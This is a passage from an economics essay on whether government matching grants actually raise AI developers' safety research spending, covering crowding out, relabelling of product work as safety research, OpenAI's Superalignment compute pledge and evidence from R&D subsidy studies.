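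The threat to withhold the grant can work even if the firm doesn't fully believe it. Suppose the firm thinks the government might release the money after a refusal, and can set its own spending after finding out. It accepts a threshold of 150 as long as it puts the chance of a release below about 37 per cent. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, it still accepts a threshold of about 138, which gives total research of 188. So a government with a moderate reputation for firmness could do better with a modest threshold than with an ambitious one.

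The government's threat to withhold the money is easiest to believe when it has another use for the money that it values as much, because it then loses nothing by withholding it. A firm has the least reason to believe the threat when the government has already announced the spending, as with the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million. A statutory fine would make compliance the better choice even if the firm were certain that the government would release the 50. The fine for spending less than 150 would have to exceed about 32, which is how much more the firm gains by refusing than by accepting.

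### How far the assumptions hold

The logarithms are used for convenience. A firm that cared only about profit, and could borrow for any worthwhile project, would have a fixed target for total research, the point at which another dollar of research brings in exactly a dollar. If that target is 100, an unconditional grant of 50 makes the firm cut its own spending to 50, so the public's money buys no additional research. A household in Warr's model that receives outside money spends part of the gain on the public good, but this firm has no such reason to spend more. The assumption that the firm treats public research as a perfect replacement for its own matters more than the logarithms.

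Bernheim (1986) argued that the implications would be untenable if people cared about their own contributions only through the total, and that economists should look again at why people give. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, called the predictions "very extreme and implausible" and proposed that people also enjoy the act of giving, which he called warm glow. Someone who enjoys giving does not see a dollar of tax-funded research as equivalent to a dollar they donated, so public funding only partly crowds out private giving. Andreoni finds that subsidies can raise contributions and serve the government's aims better than direct grants.

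A company has no feelings to warm, but it does have a reputation, and it gets more credit for money it gives than for money the state spends. To put this into the example, let half of the firm's interest in research be an interest in its own contribution:

0.9 ln(w − g) + 0.05 ln(g + T) + 0.05 ln g

Without a grant the firm still spends 100. With an unconditional grant of 50 it spends about 83, so the total is about 133 instead of 105. Raising the grant to 200 cuts the firm's spending only to about 65, so the additional 150 of public money displaces about 18 of private money, roughly the same as the 17 displaced by the first 50.

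Experiments with individual donors show the same declining pattern. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out that crowding out depends on how much the charity already has, so many different motives can explain a single measurement. They therefore measured crowding out at several levels of giving by others. It fell as others gave more, as Andreoni's theory predicts, but the 2014 version of their study described warm glow as weak and attributed most giving to concern for the cause. These experiments studied people giving to charity, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in a company that manages its public image.

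Outside research may also be a poor substitute for the firm's own. A university lacks access to unreleased models and may produce its results too late for the next product. In *Differentiated Public Goods*, Chung (2024) models citizens who care about different public goods to different degrees, and finds that government contributions no longer displace private ones dollar for dollar. In the one-firm example, if each dollar of outside research is worth 50 cents of the firm's own, the unconditional grant reduces the firm's spending to 77.5 instead of 55. If outside research is worth nothing to the firm, the grant doesn't affect its spending.

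These changes make unconditional grants look better, but they also weaken the government's bargaining position. The firm accepts a threshold to get research it values, so it will pay less if it values that research less.

| What the firm cares about | Total after an unconditional grant of 50 | Highest threshold it accepts for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only, with a fixed research target of 100 | 100 | 186 |
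| The total, as in the main example | 105 | 179 |
| Half the total, half its own contribution | 133 | 157 |
| Outside research at half the value of its own | 128 | 159 |
| Only its own research | 150 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the offer of 50 does not induce the developer to spend more than it planned. This is likely for research that mainly protects outsiders or might embarrass the developer. It may also be true of much of the exploratory work that Trout expects the market to undersupply, where that work has little bearing on existing products. For such research, a government would do better to pay for the work itself, or to compel developers by law, than to offer a voluntary match. A voluntary condition has the most effect on research that the developer wants, which is also where an unconditional grant would be most wasteful. However, if joining the scheme itself earns the developer credit,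 it may accept a higher threshold than the table suggests.

Another assumption of the model is that a dollar always buys the same amount of research. Few people can do advanced safety research, and it takes years to train more. If the firm and the government are the only employers of such people, and a 1 per cent rise in pay leads to 1 per cent more research, then doubling total spending from 100 to 200 yields only 41 per cent more research, because pay also rises by 41 per cent. If the supply of researchers could not grow at all, the extra 100 would go entirely into higher pay. The leverage ratio would be three in either case, so a fund that counted only money would miss the difference. Scarcity reduces the benefit of every scheme, especially those that raise spending most. A firm that foresees the higher pay also has less reason to accept a demanding threshold. The effect should fade as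 more people enter the field, and contributions of computing time don't directly raise salaries.

Public research can also make the firm's own work more productive, for instance by producing a test its engineers can build on. This pushes towards crowding in, but only modestly. If the grant of 50 made each of the firm's research dollars go 50 per cent further, the firm would spend 70, which is more than 55 but still less than 100. It could get the same results for less and would use some of the saving elsewhere. For its spending to rise above 100, the public research would have to make the firm care more about safety relative to its other spending. In the formula, a would have to rise from 0.1 to more than about 0.143. A public study that revealed an expensive flaw in the firm's products might do that, but a slightly better testing tool probably would not.

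The last assumption is that there is only one public good. Warr notes that the proof does not extend directly to several goods that people fund privately and simultaneously, so neutrality can fail there. But a second good can also defeat a threshold. In one version of Song's model, two parties contribute first to a good covered by a conditional promise and then to another good with no condition. As long as both still give something to the second good, the promise does not benefit the party that made it, because each can offset what it paid towards the first good by giving less to the second. A developer might likewise meet a threshold for alignment research in full and recover the cost by cutting its voluntary spending on biosecurity. The government would see the 150 it had asked for, and would have to look at the rest of the company's safety budget to find the cut.

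## How existing spending comes to be counted as new

A developer can meet a match in full and still add very little. If it leaves the rest of its safety budget alone, the amount it adds is

new private money = required match − existing spending that qualifies

or zero, if the existing spending is larger than the match. Existing spending here includes planned work that hasn't begun. Suppose the government offers $100 million of seed money with a one-to-one match, and the developer already plans to spend $80 million on work that qualifies. It will report $100 million but add only $20 million. The reported leverage ratio is 1. The true ratio, which counts only new money, is 0.2.

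Each extra dollar of existing work that the government accepts therefore reduces new research by a dollar, until no new research is left. A higher match ratio increases new research. With the same seed money and a two-to-one match, the developer would have to add $120 million, six times as much, although it might refuse if the law allowed. Its cheapest response to any match is to get more of its existing spending to qualify, which it can often do without lying.

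### Product work as safety research

Suppose a developer spends $20 million on finding out whether its models deceive their testers, $60 million on making its chatbot more reliable and $70 million on training the chatbot to follow instructions. It could describe all $150 million as safety research. How much new spending a $100 million match requires depends on how much of this the government counts as safety research.

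| Work that the government accepts | Existing spending that qualifies | New money |
|---|---|---|
| Research on deception | $20 million | $80 million |
| Research on deception, and reliability | $80 million | $20 million |
| All three | $150 million | $0 |

A developer would have worked to reduce hallucination without a match, because customers already pay for reliability, as Trout argued. The developer may still be honest in counting that work as safety research, since a chatbot that invents fewer drug doses will harm fewer patients.

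In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how far safety overlaps with general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on tests that researchers use to measure safety.

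Scores on two popular tests of alignment largely rose with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 79 per cent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62 per cent for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost identical. A developer could therefore expect to improve its alignment scores just by training a larger model, and might present part of the cost as alignment research.

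Ren and colleagues point out that the capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 per cent on average, which makes MT-Bench look like one more capability test. The comparison is a little unfair because a combined score smooths out the oddities of individual tests, so each test tends to correlate better with it than with any other single test. The combined score captured 70.8 per cent of the variation in the capability results, which implies that a typical capability test correlated with it at about 84 per cent (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench comes close to that level, while Chatbot Arena is well below it but still far above the 40 per cent that Ren and colleagues treat as the upper limit of a low correlation.

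Chatbot Arena records which answers people prefer, and MT-Bench's grading criteria are meant to follow those preferences closely. A team studying deception would have little use for either test. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. It probably matters more to a funder that Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would overlap with capability, and that intuitive arguments on both sides sounded equally convincing. An official reading a persuasive project description may have the same difficulty.

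Even a perfect test of overlap would solve only part of the problem, because the developer could still count the $20 million of research on deception. That work is plainly safety research, but the developer was going to do it anyway.

### Planned projects and double counting

A baseline can exclude the work a developer does now, but the developer can still bring forward work it had planned for later. Suppose it intends to spend $60 million a year on safety research, and an incremental match requires $100 million next year. It starts $40 million of the following year's projects early and cuts the later year's budget to $20 million. Over the two years it spends $120 million, as it had planned, but the fund reports $40 million of new money in the first year.

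The public does gain something, because a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is more useful if it arrives a year sooner. That could be worth a good deal in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it is still worth much less than $40 million of extra research.

Bringing projects forward works best against a one-off match. If the government sets the same requirement every year, the developer runs out of projects to bring forward. Assuming it can start them only one year early, it needs $20 million of new money in the second year and $40 million in each year after that.

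Governments can also count the same contribution twice. Suppose a developer gives $100 million to a laboratory that the British and American governments each support with $100 million. If the developer reports the gift to both, each government can announce that private money has matched its own. Together they have spent $200 million to the developer's $100 million, so the joint leverage ratio is 0.5. If the developer would have given $80 million anyway, only $20 million is new and the true ratio is 20 ÷ 200, or 0.1, which neither government could discover from its own records.

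### Computing credits at list price

A contribution in kind can be valued in several ways. Suppose a developer offers researchers credits worth $100 million at its published prices. Large customers pay $70 million for the same computing, which costs the developer $30 million to supply. If 40 per cent of the credits expire unused, the developer's cost falls to $18 million, but it can still report $100 million and meet the match.

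The cost of supply can also be the wrong figure, because what the credits cost a developer depends on whether it has spare chips at the time. When it is short of chips, each hour of computing it gives to researchers is an hour it can't sell, so the credits cost it close to the $70 million that customers would have paid. When the chips would otherwise be idle, the credits may cost it little more than the electricity.

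The largest recent pledges of this kind went to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that applies AI to scientific research. On 8 October 2026, eleven technology companies promised it $2.4 billion in computing and AI tools, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The programme covers energy, health, space and other sciences, so most of the work will probably have little to do with AI safety. The government had announced its own $5 billion in July, so it evidently hadn't waited for the companies' pledges.

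A fund that required a match would still face the same valuation problem. The Vanguard USA, a news site, reports that the White House's fact sheet gave no delivery period, no breakdown by agency and no explanation of how the dollar values were calculated. At face value, the pledges come to 48 cents for each dollar of the government's $5 billion. If the credits and tools cost the companies 30 per cent of their stated value, as in the example above, the companies would give up $720 million, or about 14 cents per public dollar. The true percentage could be higher or lower, and probably differs a lot between a company that makes chips and one that rents them.

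The contribution from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, could also be counted twice. The company is listed among the eleven, with a pledge of $50 million. It also announced that it will give federal science agencies and their research partners up to $50 million in credits over three years. The two figures may describe the same credits, in which case adding them would overstate the contribution by $50 million.

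Under the same scheme, Amazon will apply the credits to existing contracts. An agency that had budgeted $10 million for Amazon's computing could pay with credits instead. This would save public money, but the agency would do no more research unless it spent the savings on it.

### Cuts to other safety work

The formula assumes that the developer leaves the rest of its safety budget alone. If it doesn't, the effect on its total safety spending is

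change in total = new private money − cuts to other safety work

Suppose a developer meets a $100 million match with $80 million of existing work and $20 million of new money. It then cuts $30 million from safety work that did not qualify for the match, such as protecting its models against theft. Its total safety spending falls by $10 million, but the fund's accounts still show a leverage ratio of 1, and every invoice in them may be genuine.

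A developer can make such cuts without moving any money. It might transfer its five best researchers from an internal project to the matched one and replace them with less experienced staff. Both budgets would stay the same, but the internal work would get worse.

It is hard to prove that a match caused a cut, because a developer might have reduced its security budget anyway, for example because the work was finished. A government could require developers to report their whole safety budget every year, which would expose large cuts. But a developer could hide a cut by including product work in the total, so the government would again have to decide what counts as safety research.

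### Relabelling under a Chinese tax break

The best measurement of relabelling comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which studied InnoCom, a programme that cuts taxes for companies that spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, a company that qualified paid income tax at 15 per cent instead of the standard 25 per cent. To qualify, large firms had to spend at least 3 per cent of their sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4 per cent and small firms 6 per cent. A firm that fell just short lost the entire tax cut. Economists call such a sudden jump a notch. A match that a developer must meet in full to release seed money also creates a notch.

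Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, which covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year. In 2011, firms clustered just above 3, 4 and 6 per cent, and each cluster consisted of firms of the size to which that threshold applied. Large foreign-owned firms had other tax breaks before 2008 and showed no clustering, but they began to cluster at 3 per cent once the government abolished those breaks. The tax cut was therefore almost certainly the cause. Chen and colleagues estimated that, within the range of firms that might respond, the thresholds raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25 per cent for large firms, 17 per cent for medium-sized firms and 10 per cent for small ones.

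Chinese accounting makes it possible to estimate how much of the reported R&D was real, because companies report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. A firm that relabels an office salary as R&D raises its reported R&D and lowers its other administrative expenses by the same amount. Among large firms, administrative expenses other than R&D dropped abruptly at the threshold by 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Smaller firms showed similar drops at their own thresholds, and no group showed one at another group's threshold. Firms did not seem to falsify their sales, perhaps because the tax authorities could check them against trading partners' invoices.

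Firms that join the programme differ from firms that stay out, so the drop alone does not measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax saving against the cost of real research and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They set the model's parameters to best match the behaviour of large firms, which do more than 80 per cent of the R&D. They estimated that, on average, participating firms had relabelled 24.2 per cent of the R&D they reported, and that firms with few good research opportunities relabelled most. The share was 4.3 per cent for the firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth.

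Real R&D increased too, by 16.4 per cent for the median participant. But relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D, which is the figure that matters for a match, than of the total. If a firm reports 100 of R&D, about 24 is relabelled and 76 is real. If its real R&D rose by 16.4 per cent, it was spending about 65 before. Its reported R&D therefore rose by 35, of which 24, or nearly 70 per cent, was relabelling. This calculation is approximate because it combines an average with a median.

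Some of the drop in administrative expenses may have been legitimate. Firms could have cut office costs to pay for research, or noticed R&D that they had previously recorded as something else. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, their estimated cost of relabelling rose slightly and their other estimates did not change.

Their simulations also suggest that larger rewards lead to more relabelling. With the threshold at 6 per cent of sales, lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 per cent raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A government that offers more generous seed money might likewise get both more research and more relabelling.

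Relabelling could be more or less common among AI developers than it was among the Chinese firms. Chinese tax officials had an accounting category for R&D, and firms had to pass a special audit. Safety research has no comparable category, so developers could probably relabel other spending as safety research more easily. But there are only a few large developers, so a government could examine each one closely. Chen and colleagues find that a notch can work better than an ordinary tax credit where relabelling is easy, because the authorities can concentrate their audits on fewer firms. The Chinese programme also later required three years of qualifying R&D, which would make it harder for firms to qualify by bringing projects forward.

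### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

An auditor would need an AI developer's internal accounts to look for the same pattern, because developers rarely publish their safety budgets. OpenAI once made an unusually specific promise about its resources, but outsiders found the promise very hard to check.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

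Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. The team drew its computing from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely rejected its requests for more. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

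One source told Kahn that there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured enough chips to provide 100 units of computing a year. Giving the team 20 per cent a year for four years would total 80 units, while giving it 5 per cent a year would total 20. The source mentioned a third possibility, providing 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In that case, OpenAI could have been on schedule even if it had given the team almost nothing before disbanding it.

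It was equally unclear which work the pledge covered. In 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the computing for safety efforts across the company, and that it still upheld the commitment. The original announcement partly supports the first claim, since OpenAI described the Superalignment team as its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI had reserved the computing in that announcement for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its letter to the senators, it referred more broadly to AI safety, which could include routine testing of products already on sale.

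The choice of definition could make a large difference. Suppose the pledge was worth 20 units, and OpenAI had already planned to use 15 units on routine safety work. Under the narrow definition, it would have had to add 20 units for superintelligence research, minus any it had already planned to use on that. Under the broad definition, it could count the 15 and add only 5. Kahn's sources might then be right that the team didn't get enough, and OpenAI might also be right that it was keeping its promise.

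The pledge also covers only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's total as capacity grows. If capacity has since increased tenfold, even 20 units a year would be only 2 per cent of the current total. The four years end in July 2027. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing it had secured when it made the promise and which projects it has counted since.

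## What studies of research grants find about private spending

For decades, economists have tried to measure how government grants change companies' own research spending. None of the studies below concerns AI safety, and only some of the grants required companies to contribute their own money. But the studies show how much a required match can differ from the additional private spending it produces.

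### Why leverage ratios mislead

Companies that win grants differ from those that don't. Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, studied Israeli manufacturers that did research between 1990 and 1995. In 1995, those with a government subsidy spent an average of 8.7 million shekels of their own money on R&D, nearly seven times as much as those without one. They also had twice as many employees, so they would probably have spent more even without the subsidy.

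Lach then excluded every firm that already had a subsidy in 1994. Of the remaining 62, 11 received one in 1995, and they typically spent about as much of their own money as the other 51. Eleven firms are too few to rule out an effect, but the comparison shows no sign of one close to sevenfold.

Leverage ratios also don't show what companies would have spent without subsidies. In 1995 Israeli manufacturers spent about 1,048 million shekels of their own on R&D and received 282 million in subsidies, a leverage ratio of 3.7. Most grant contracts required a one-to-one match, so the government could just as correctly have reported a ratio of 1.

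The way officials choose companies can bias a simple comparison in either direction. An agency that picks the most commercially promising proposals tends to fund projects that companies would have financed themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the successful products that follow create an "illusion of success". A programme that helps struggling firms looks less effective than it is, because its recipients do badly even if the money helps them. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues found in *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* that simple comparisons understated the effects of a British subsidy for this reason.

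### How economists estimate the counterfactual

Economists can estimate a grant's effect by comparing companies that narrowly won one with companies that narrowly missed out, a method called regression discontinuity. When an agency ranks 11 applicants and has money for two, the companies in second and third place are probably much alike, so if the second does more research afterwards, the grant is the likely cause. Economists compare many such pairs. The method works only if the officials who rank the applicants can't move a favoured company above the cut-off. It also measures the effect only near the cut-off. The grant may have done less for the company in first place, which might easily have found private money.

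Changes in the rules can produce a similar comparison. If a government increases support for companies with fewer than 50 employees, a company with 49 gets more than a company with 51 for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research. Economists can also check whether the two companies differed before the change.

A third approach uses an instrument, something that changes how much public money a company receives but doesn't otherwise affect its research plans. For example, a government may fund more military research because of a foreign threat, and some industries will get more of the new money than others. If private research then rises most in those industries, the public money probably caused the rise. Economists can argue that an instrument has no other effect on private research, but they can't fully test this.

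### Grants without a match

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme gives research grants to companies with fewer than 500 employees and requires no private contribution. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) estimated several equations together to separate the grants' effect on companies' research from the tendency of grants to go to companies that already did more. Wallsten found that larger companies and those that appeared to do more research won more grants, but that the grants crowded out the companies' own R&D spending "dollar for dollar". A company that won $1 million therefore did no more research than it would have without the grant, and had $1 million of its own money to spend on something else.

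*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found much more favourable results in the US Department of Energy's part of the same programme. Department officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many will win. On average, 11 companies compete for fewer than two awards. Howell compared companies just above and below the cut-off, using data on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. A first-stage grant, worth up to $150,000 by the end of that period, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports an increase from 10 to 19 per cent.

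Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, estimates that a first-stage grant increased companies' number of employees by 19 per cent and their revenue by 15 per cent. The estimated increase in patents was about 250 per cent, counting frequently cited patents more heavily.

These results contradict Wallsten's less directly than they seem to. Howell measured venture capital and patents, whereas Wallsten measured companies' research spending. Some of the winners' venture capital may also have been diverted from companies that narrowly missed a grant. The companies were different too. Lach describes Wallsten's as young, technology-intensive and publicly traded, so they could raise money by selling shares. Many of Howell's applicants were start-ups with few other sources of money, and the grants did most for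 those that were shortest of cash.

Howell found less benefit where companies had more money or experience. A second-stage grant of up to $1 million doubled a company's weighted patents, but the averages in the report put the effect per dollar at about a tenth of that of a first-stage grant. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a review of Howell's research, says that grants seem to crowd out private investment among larger companies that win many of them. It also reports that almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners, disproportionately those with venture capital, never applied for the second stage. The rules barred applicants from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors, and companies that could get money elsewhere had less reason to accept such terms.

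### Grants that companies had to match

The Israeli programme is the closest to a matching requirement. Companies applied for grants for particular projects, and the government usually paid half of the approved budget. If the project led to a successful product, the company repaid the grant through royalties. The law required officials to support every eligible proposal, so they could not reject a project on the grounds that the company would have done it without the grant.

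Lach explains what this can do to a company's spending. Suppose a project costs 100 and the government pays 50. If the company would not have done the project without the grant, its own research spending rises by 50. If it would have paid the full 100, its spending falls by 50. Let s be the share of grant money that goes to projects of the latter kind. As long as the company doesn't change its other projects, the change in its own spending per unit of grant is

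(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s

So even if half of the money goes to projects that would not otherwise have happened, the programme adds no private research on average, because the gains from those projects only offset the savings on projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

Lach (2002) estimates that each subsidised shekel led companies to spend an average of 0.23 extra shekels of their own on R&D. By the formula, that would mean about 38 per cent of the subsidy money went to projects that would have happened anyway. The estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and an effect of zero would put that share at 50 per cent. The estimate may also be sensitive to the method, since a 2000 draft of the paper put the average long-run effect at 0.41.

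The average combines very different results for small and large companies. Small companies spent 11 extra shekels for each shekel of subsidy. A matching requirement can't explain this figure, because it accounts for at most 1 extra shekel per shekel of subsidy. Unless the estimate is too high, the grants must have led small companies to start other projects. A grant might have paid for a laboratory that made later projects cheaper, or helped a company get a bank loan. Large companies appear to have cut their own spending, although this result was not statistically significant. They affect the total more because companies with more than 300 employees received 82 per cent of the subsidies in 1995.

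In Britain, large firms took investment subsidies "without increasing activity", even though companies had to pay more than half of the cost themselves. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) found this in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, which studied subsidies for investment in disadvantaged areas. European rules determined which areas qualified, and the team used changes in those rules as instruments to estimate the subsidies' effect. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10 per cent, but only because small firms grew.

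What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, notes that companies had to pay 65 per cent of a project's cost. That is £1.86 of private money for each public pound (65 ÷ 35), nearly twice a one-to-one match. Large companies could evidently meet the condition with investments they would have made anyway. The evidence is indirect, because the subsidies paid for investment in general and the study measured jobs, not research. However, the earlier version of the study cites firms with more than 150 employees as an example of larger firms, so companies did not have to be very large to do this.

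A study of grants to 171 large firms in northern Italy also found no effect, according to the slides *The causal effects of R&D grants*. That programme required companies to share the cost too. Howell's results were more positive, but the companies in the two studies also differed in size and industry, so the comparison doesn't prove that matching is harmful.

### Larger companies and other subsidies

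A government that introduces a match probably already subsidises the same companies, usually through the tax system. Pless (2021), in *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?*, examined how grants and tax credits interact in the UK. Companies with fewer than 50 employees qualified for grants that covered a larger share of a project's cost. Pless compared companies on either side of that threshold before and after the government made tax credits more generous. A 39 per cent increase in the tax credit rate strengthened the effect of grants so much that small companies' R&D spending more than doubled.

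The result was the reverse for larger companies. Those with fewer than 500 employees received tax credits about 17 percentage points higher than companies just above that size, but a grant had only half as large an effect on their R&D. Pless infers that larger companies were already making all their profitable investments, so the extra public money paid for research they would have done anyway. Part of the effect may arise simply because UK companies can't claim tax credits on research that a grant has paid for. Pless is also more cautious about small companies in the published version, saying only that a shortage of finance is "likely at play".

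Pless's study measures how one subsidy changes the effect of another, not how much research a grant produces on its own. It is still relevant to proposals such as the 25 per cent tax credit for AI security research that Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests. If developers behaved like the larger companies in the study, giving them both that credit and a matching grant would add less research than the sum of what each would add alone.

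Evidence from defence research is more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) uses data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French companies. To isolate the effect of public money, it uses changes in predicted defence R&D as an instrument. It finds that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded R&D.

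The dollar value of this effect depends on how much companies and the government already spend. Suppose companies in one industry spend $900 million and the government spends $100 million. A 10 per cent increase in public money costs $10 million and brings in $45–54 million of private research, or about $5 per public dollar. If companies and the government spend $500 million each, the same percentage increase costs $50 million and brings in $25–30 million, or about 50 cents per public dollar. A fund could therefore use the same percentage to make quite different claims about its leverage.

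Military research contracts also differ from grants in that the government is often the eventual customer. A company may spend more of its own money after winning a defence contract because it hopes to sell the resulting aircraft or radio. Safety research rarely offers the prospect of such a sale.

### What it means to find no crowding out

Researchers who combine these studies mostly reject crowding out, which is a weaker result than it sounds. If private research spending changes by x dollars for each public dollar, total research spending rises by 1 + x dollars. If x is −1, crowding out is complete and the public dollar adds nothing to the total. If x is zero, companies spend what they would have spent anyway. If x is positive, the grant has brought in extra private money.

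The table shows different values of x for a fund with $100 million of public money and a one-to-one match. The fund could report $100 million of private contributions in every case.

| Response | x | Change in private research | Total new research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crowding out | −1 | −$100 million | $0 |
| Companies count existing spending and change nothing | 0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Companies add 7.5 cents per dollar | 0.075 | $7.5 million | $107.5 million |
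| Companies add 23 cents per dollar | 0.23 | $23 million | $123 million |
| The whole match is new money | 1 | $100 million | $200 million |

An x of zero, meaning no change in companies' own research spending, is a reasonably good result for a grant without a match, because the public still gets the research it pays for. If a matching requirement produces the same result, it has failed, because the public would have got as much from an ordinary grant.

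*The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) analysed 52 studies published since 2000. It rejected the view that subsidies crowd out private investment but found no evidence of substantial extra private spending. The British review *The impact of innovation policy is positive* found that only eight of 18 evaluations of grants, loans and subsidies showed a positive effect on R&D.

Journals make these literatures look more favourable than they should, because they prefer studies that find something. In a small study, an estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, so the small studies that reach print tend to report large effects. Economists can allow for this by fitting

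estimated effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

across all the studies, after converting their results to a common scale. The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If b₁ is positive, less precise studies report larger effects, which suggests that disappointing ones went unpublished. The constant, b₀, is the effect that a perfectly precise study would be expected to find.

*The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) used a fuller version of this method that also allowed for differences between companies, countries and research designs. It covered 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies and 251 of tax credits. Only 29 of the subsidy estimates, or 8.4 per cent, showed significant crowding out. After the corrections, an extra dollar of either kind of support brought in about 7.5 cents of private R&D. Dimos and colleagues warn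 that most of the studies were too small to detect such an effect reliably. They collected the studies in April 2018, so their average leaves out Pless's results and the work on defence research.

However, they also found that tax credits worked better for large companies than for small ones, so large companies do respond to some incentives. The credits were most effective when they covered only spending above a threshold, which is how an incremental match would work.

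### More spending and better research

Companies can report more research spending without doing more useful research. They may relabel other costs, as they did under the Chinese tax break, or pay the same scientists more. Pless looked for signs of relabelling and found none. Companies' ordinary investment did not fall, they did not pass the subsidies on to shareholders, and their productivity rose. Moretti and colleagues likewise found that the private research prompted by defence spending made companies more productive. Productivity is a sensible test of commercial research but a poor one for safety research, whose main benefit may be preventing accidents.

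Some programmes attract money without achieving their purpose. Many US states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. According to NBER's review, these credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but did not seem to create jobs or new high-tech companies. This was partly because people close to a business, such as its founder's relatives, claimed the credit for investments they would have made anyway.

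The source of the money can also change the research. Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities when federal funding in their field fell. The researchers became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but they published less, and the loss was greatest in basic and widely cited work. The review attributes this partly to a shift towards private funders, who use contracts to secure the commercial rights. If companies attached such contracts to their half of a match for independent safety research, a university could receive twice as much money and still publish less of what other laboratories need.

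### Experiments with matched donations

Researchers can rarely assign government grants at random, but charities can easily vary their letters to donors. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), Karlan and List worked with an American non-profit that wrote to about 50,000 previous donors. The non-profit offered no match in some letters, and in others promised that another donor would add $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar given.

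Offering a match increased the money raised per letter by 19 per cent, excluding the match itself. But the larger matches raised no more than the $1 match. If companies behaved the same way, a government that tripled its top-up would triple its cost per private dollar and get no extra private money.

Huck and Rasul, in *Matched fundraising* (2011), tested whether a match was needed. The Bavarian State Opera wrote to 14,000 regular visitors about a charitable project. Donors who received a plain letter gave an average of about €74. When the letter mentioned that a major donor had already committed €60,000, the average rose to €132. When it instead offered to use that money to match gifts one to one, the average was about €92. Including the match, the opera received more per gift under the matching offer. But if the opera could use the €60,000 either way, it would do better to announce the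 gift without conditions.

A government is in this position if it will fund safety research whether or not developers contribute. A large lead gift may work because donors take it as a sign that someone well informed thinks the project is worthwhile. OpenAI gave a similar reason for joining the Alignment Project when it pointed to the pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. But a developer usually knows more about AI safety than the government does, so it learns less from an official endorsement than an opera-goer learns from a rich patron's. A developer can also negotiate the terms, unlike the people who received the letters.

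### How far the results apply to AI developers

Grants raised private spending most among companies that were small or short of cash, and leading AI developers are neither. In the Israeli study, subsidies paid for between 26 and 32 per cent of the average recipient's R&D, whereas a $100 million grant would be at most 1 per cent of a very large developer's AI spending over three years. Anthropic reported $131.7 billion in cash in its share-offering documents. A developer with that much money can already pay for any safety project it wants, so a grant is more likely to replace its own spending than to make a new project possible.

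However, a safety team can be short of resources inside a rich company, as OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly was. An outside grant of computing power could have helped that team much as cash helps a start-up, provided managers did not then cut its usual allocation. None of the studies tests this, because they measure the spending of whole companies.

The effect of a grant also depends on the kind of research it funds. Most of the grants studied supported commercial projects, which companies have their own reasons to pursue. For safety research that brings a developer no profit, the value of s in Lach's formula would be lower and a match would add more, but only if developers accepted it.

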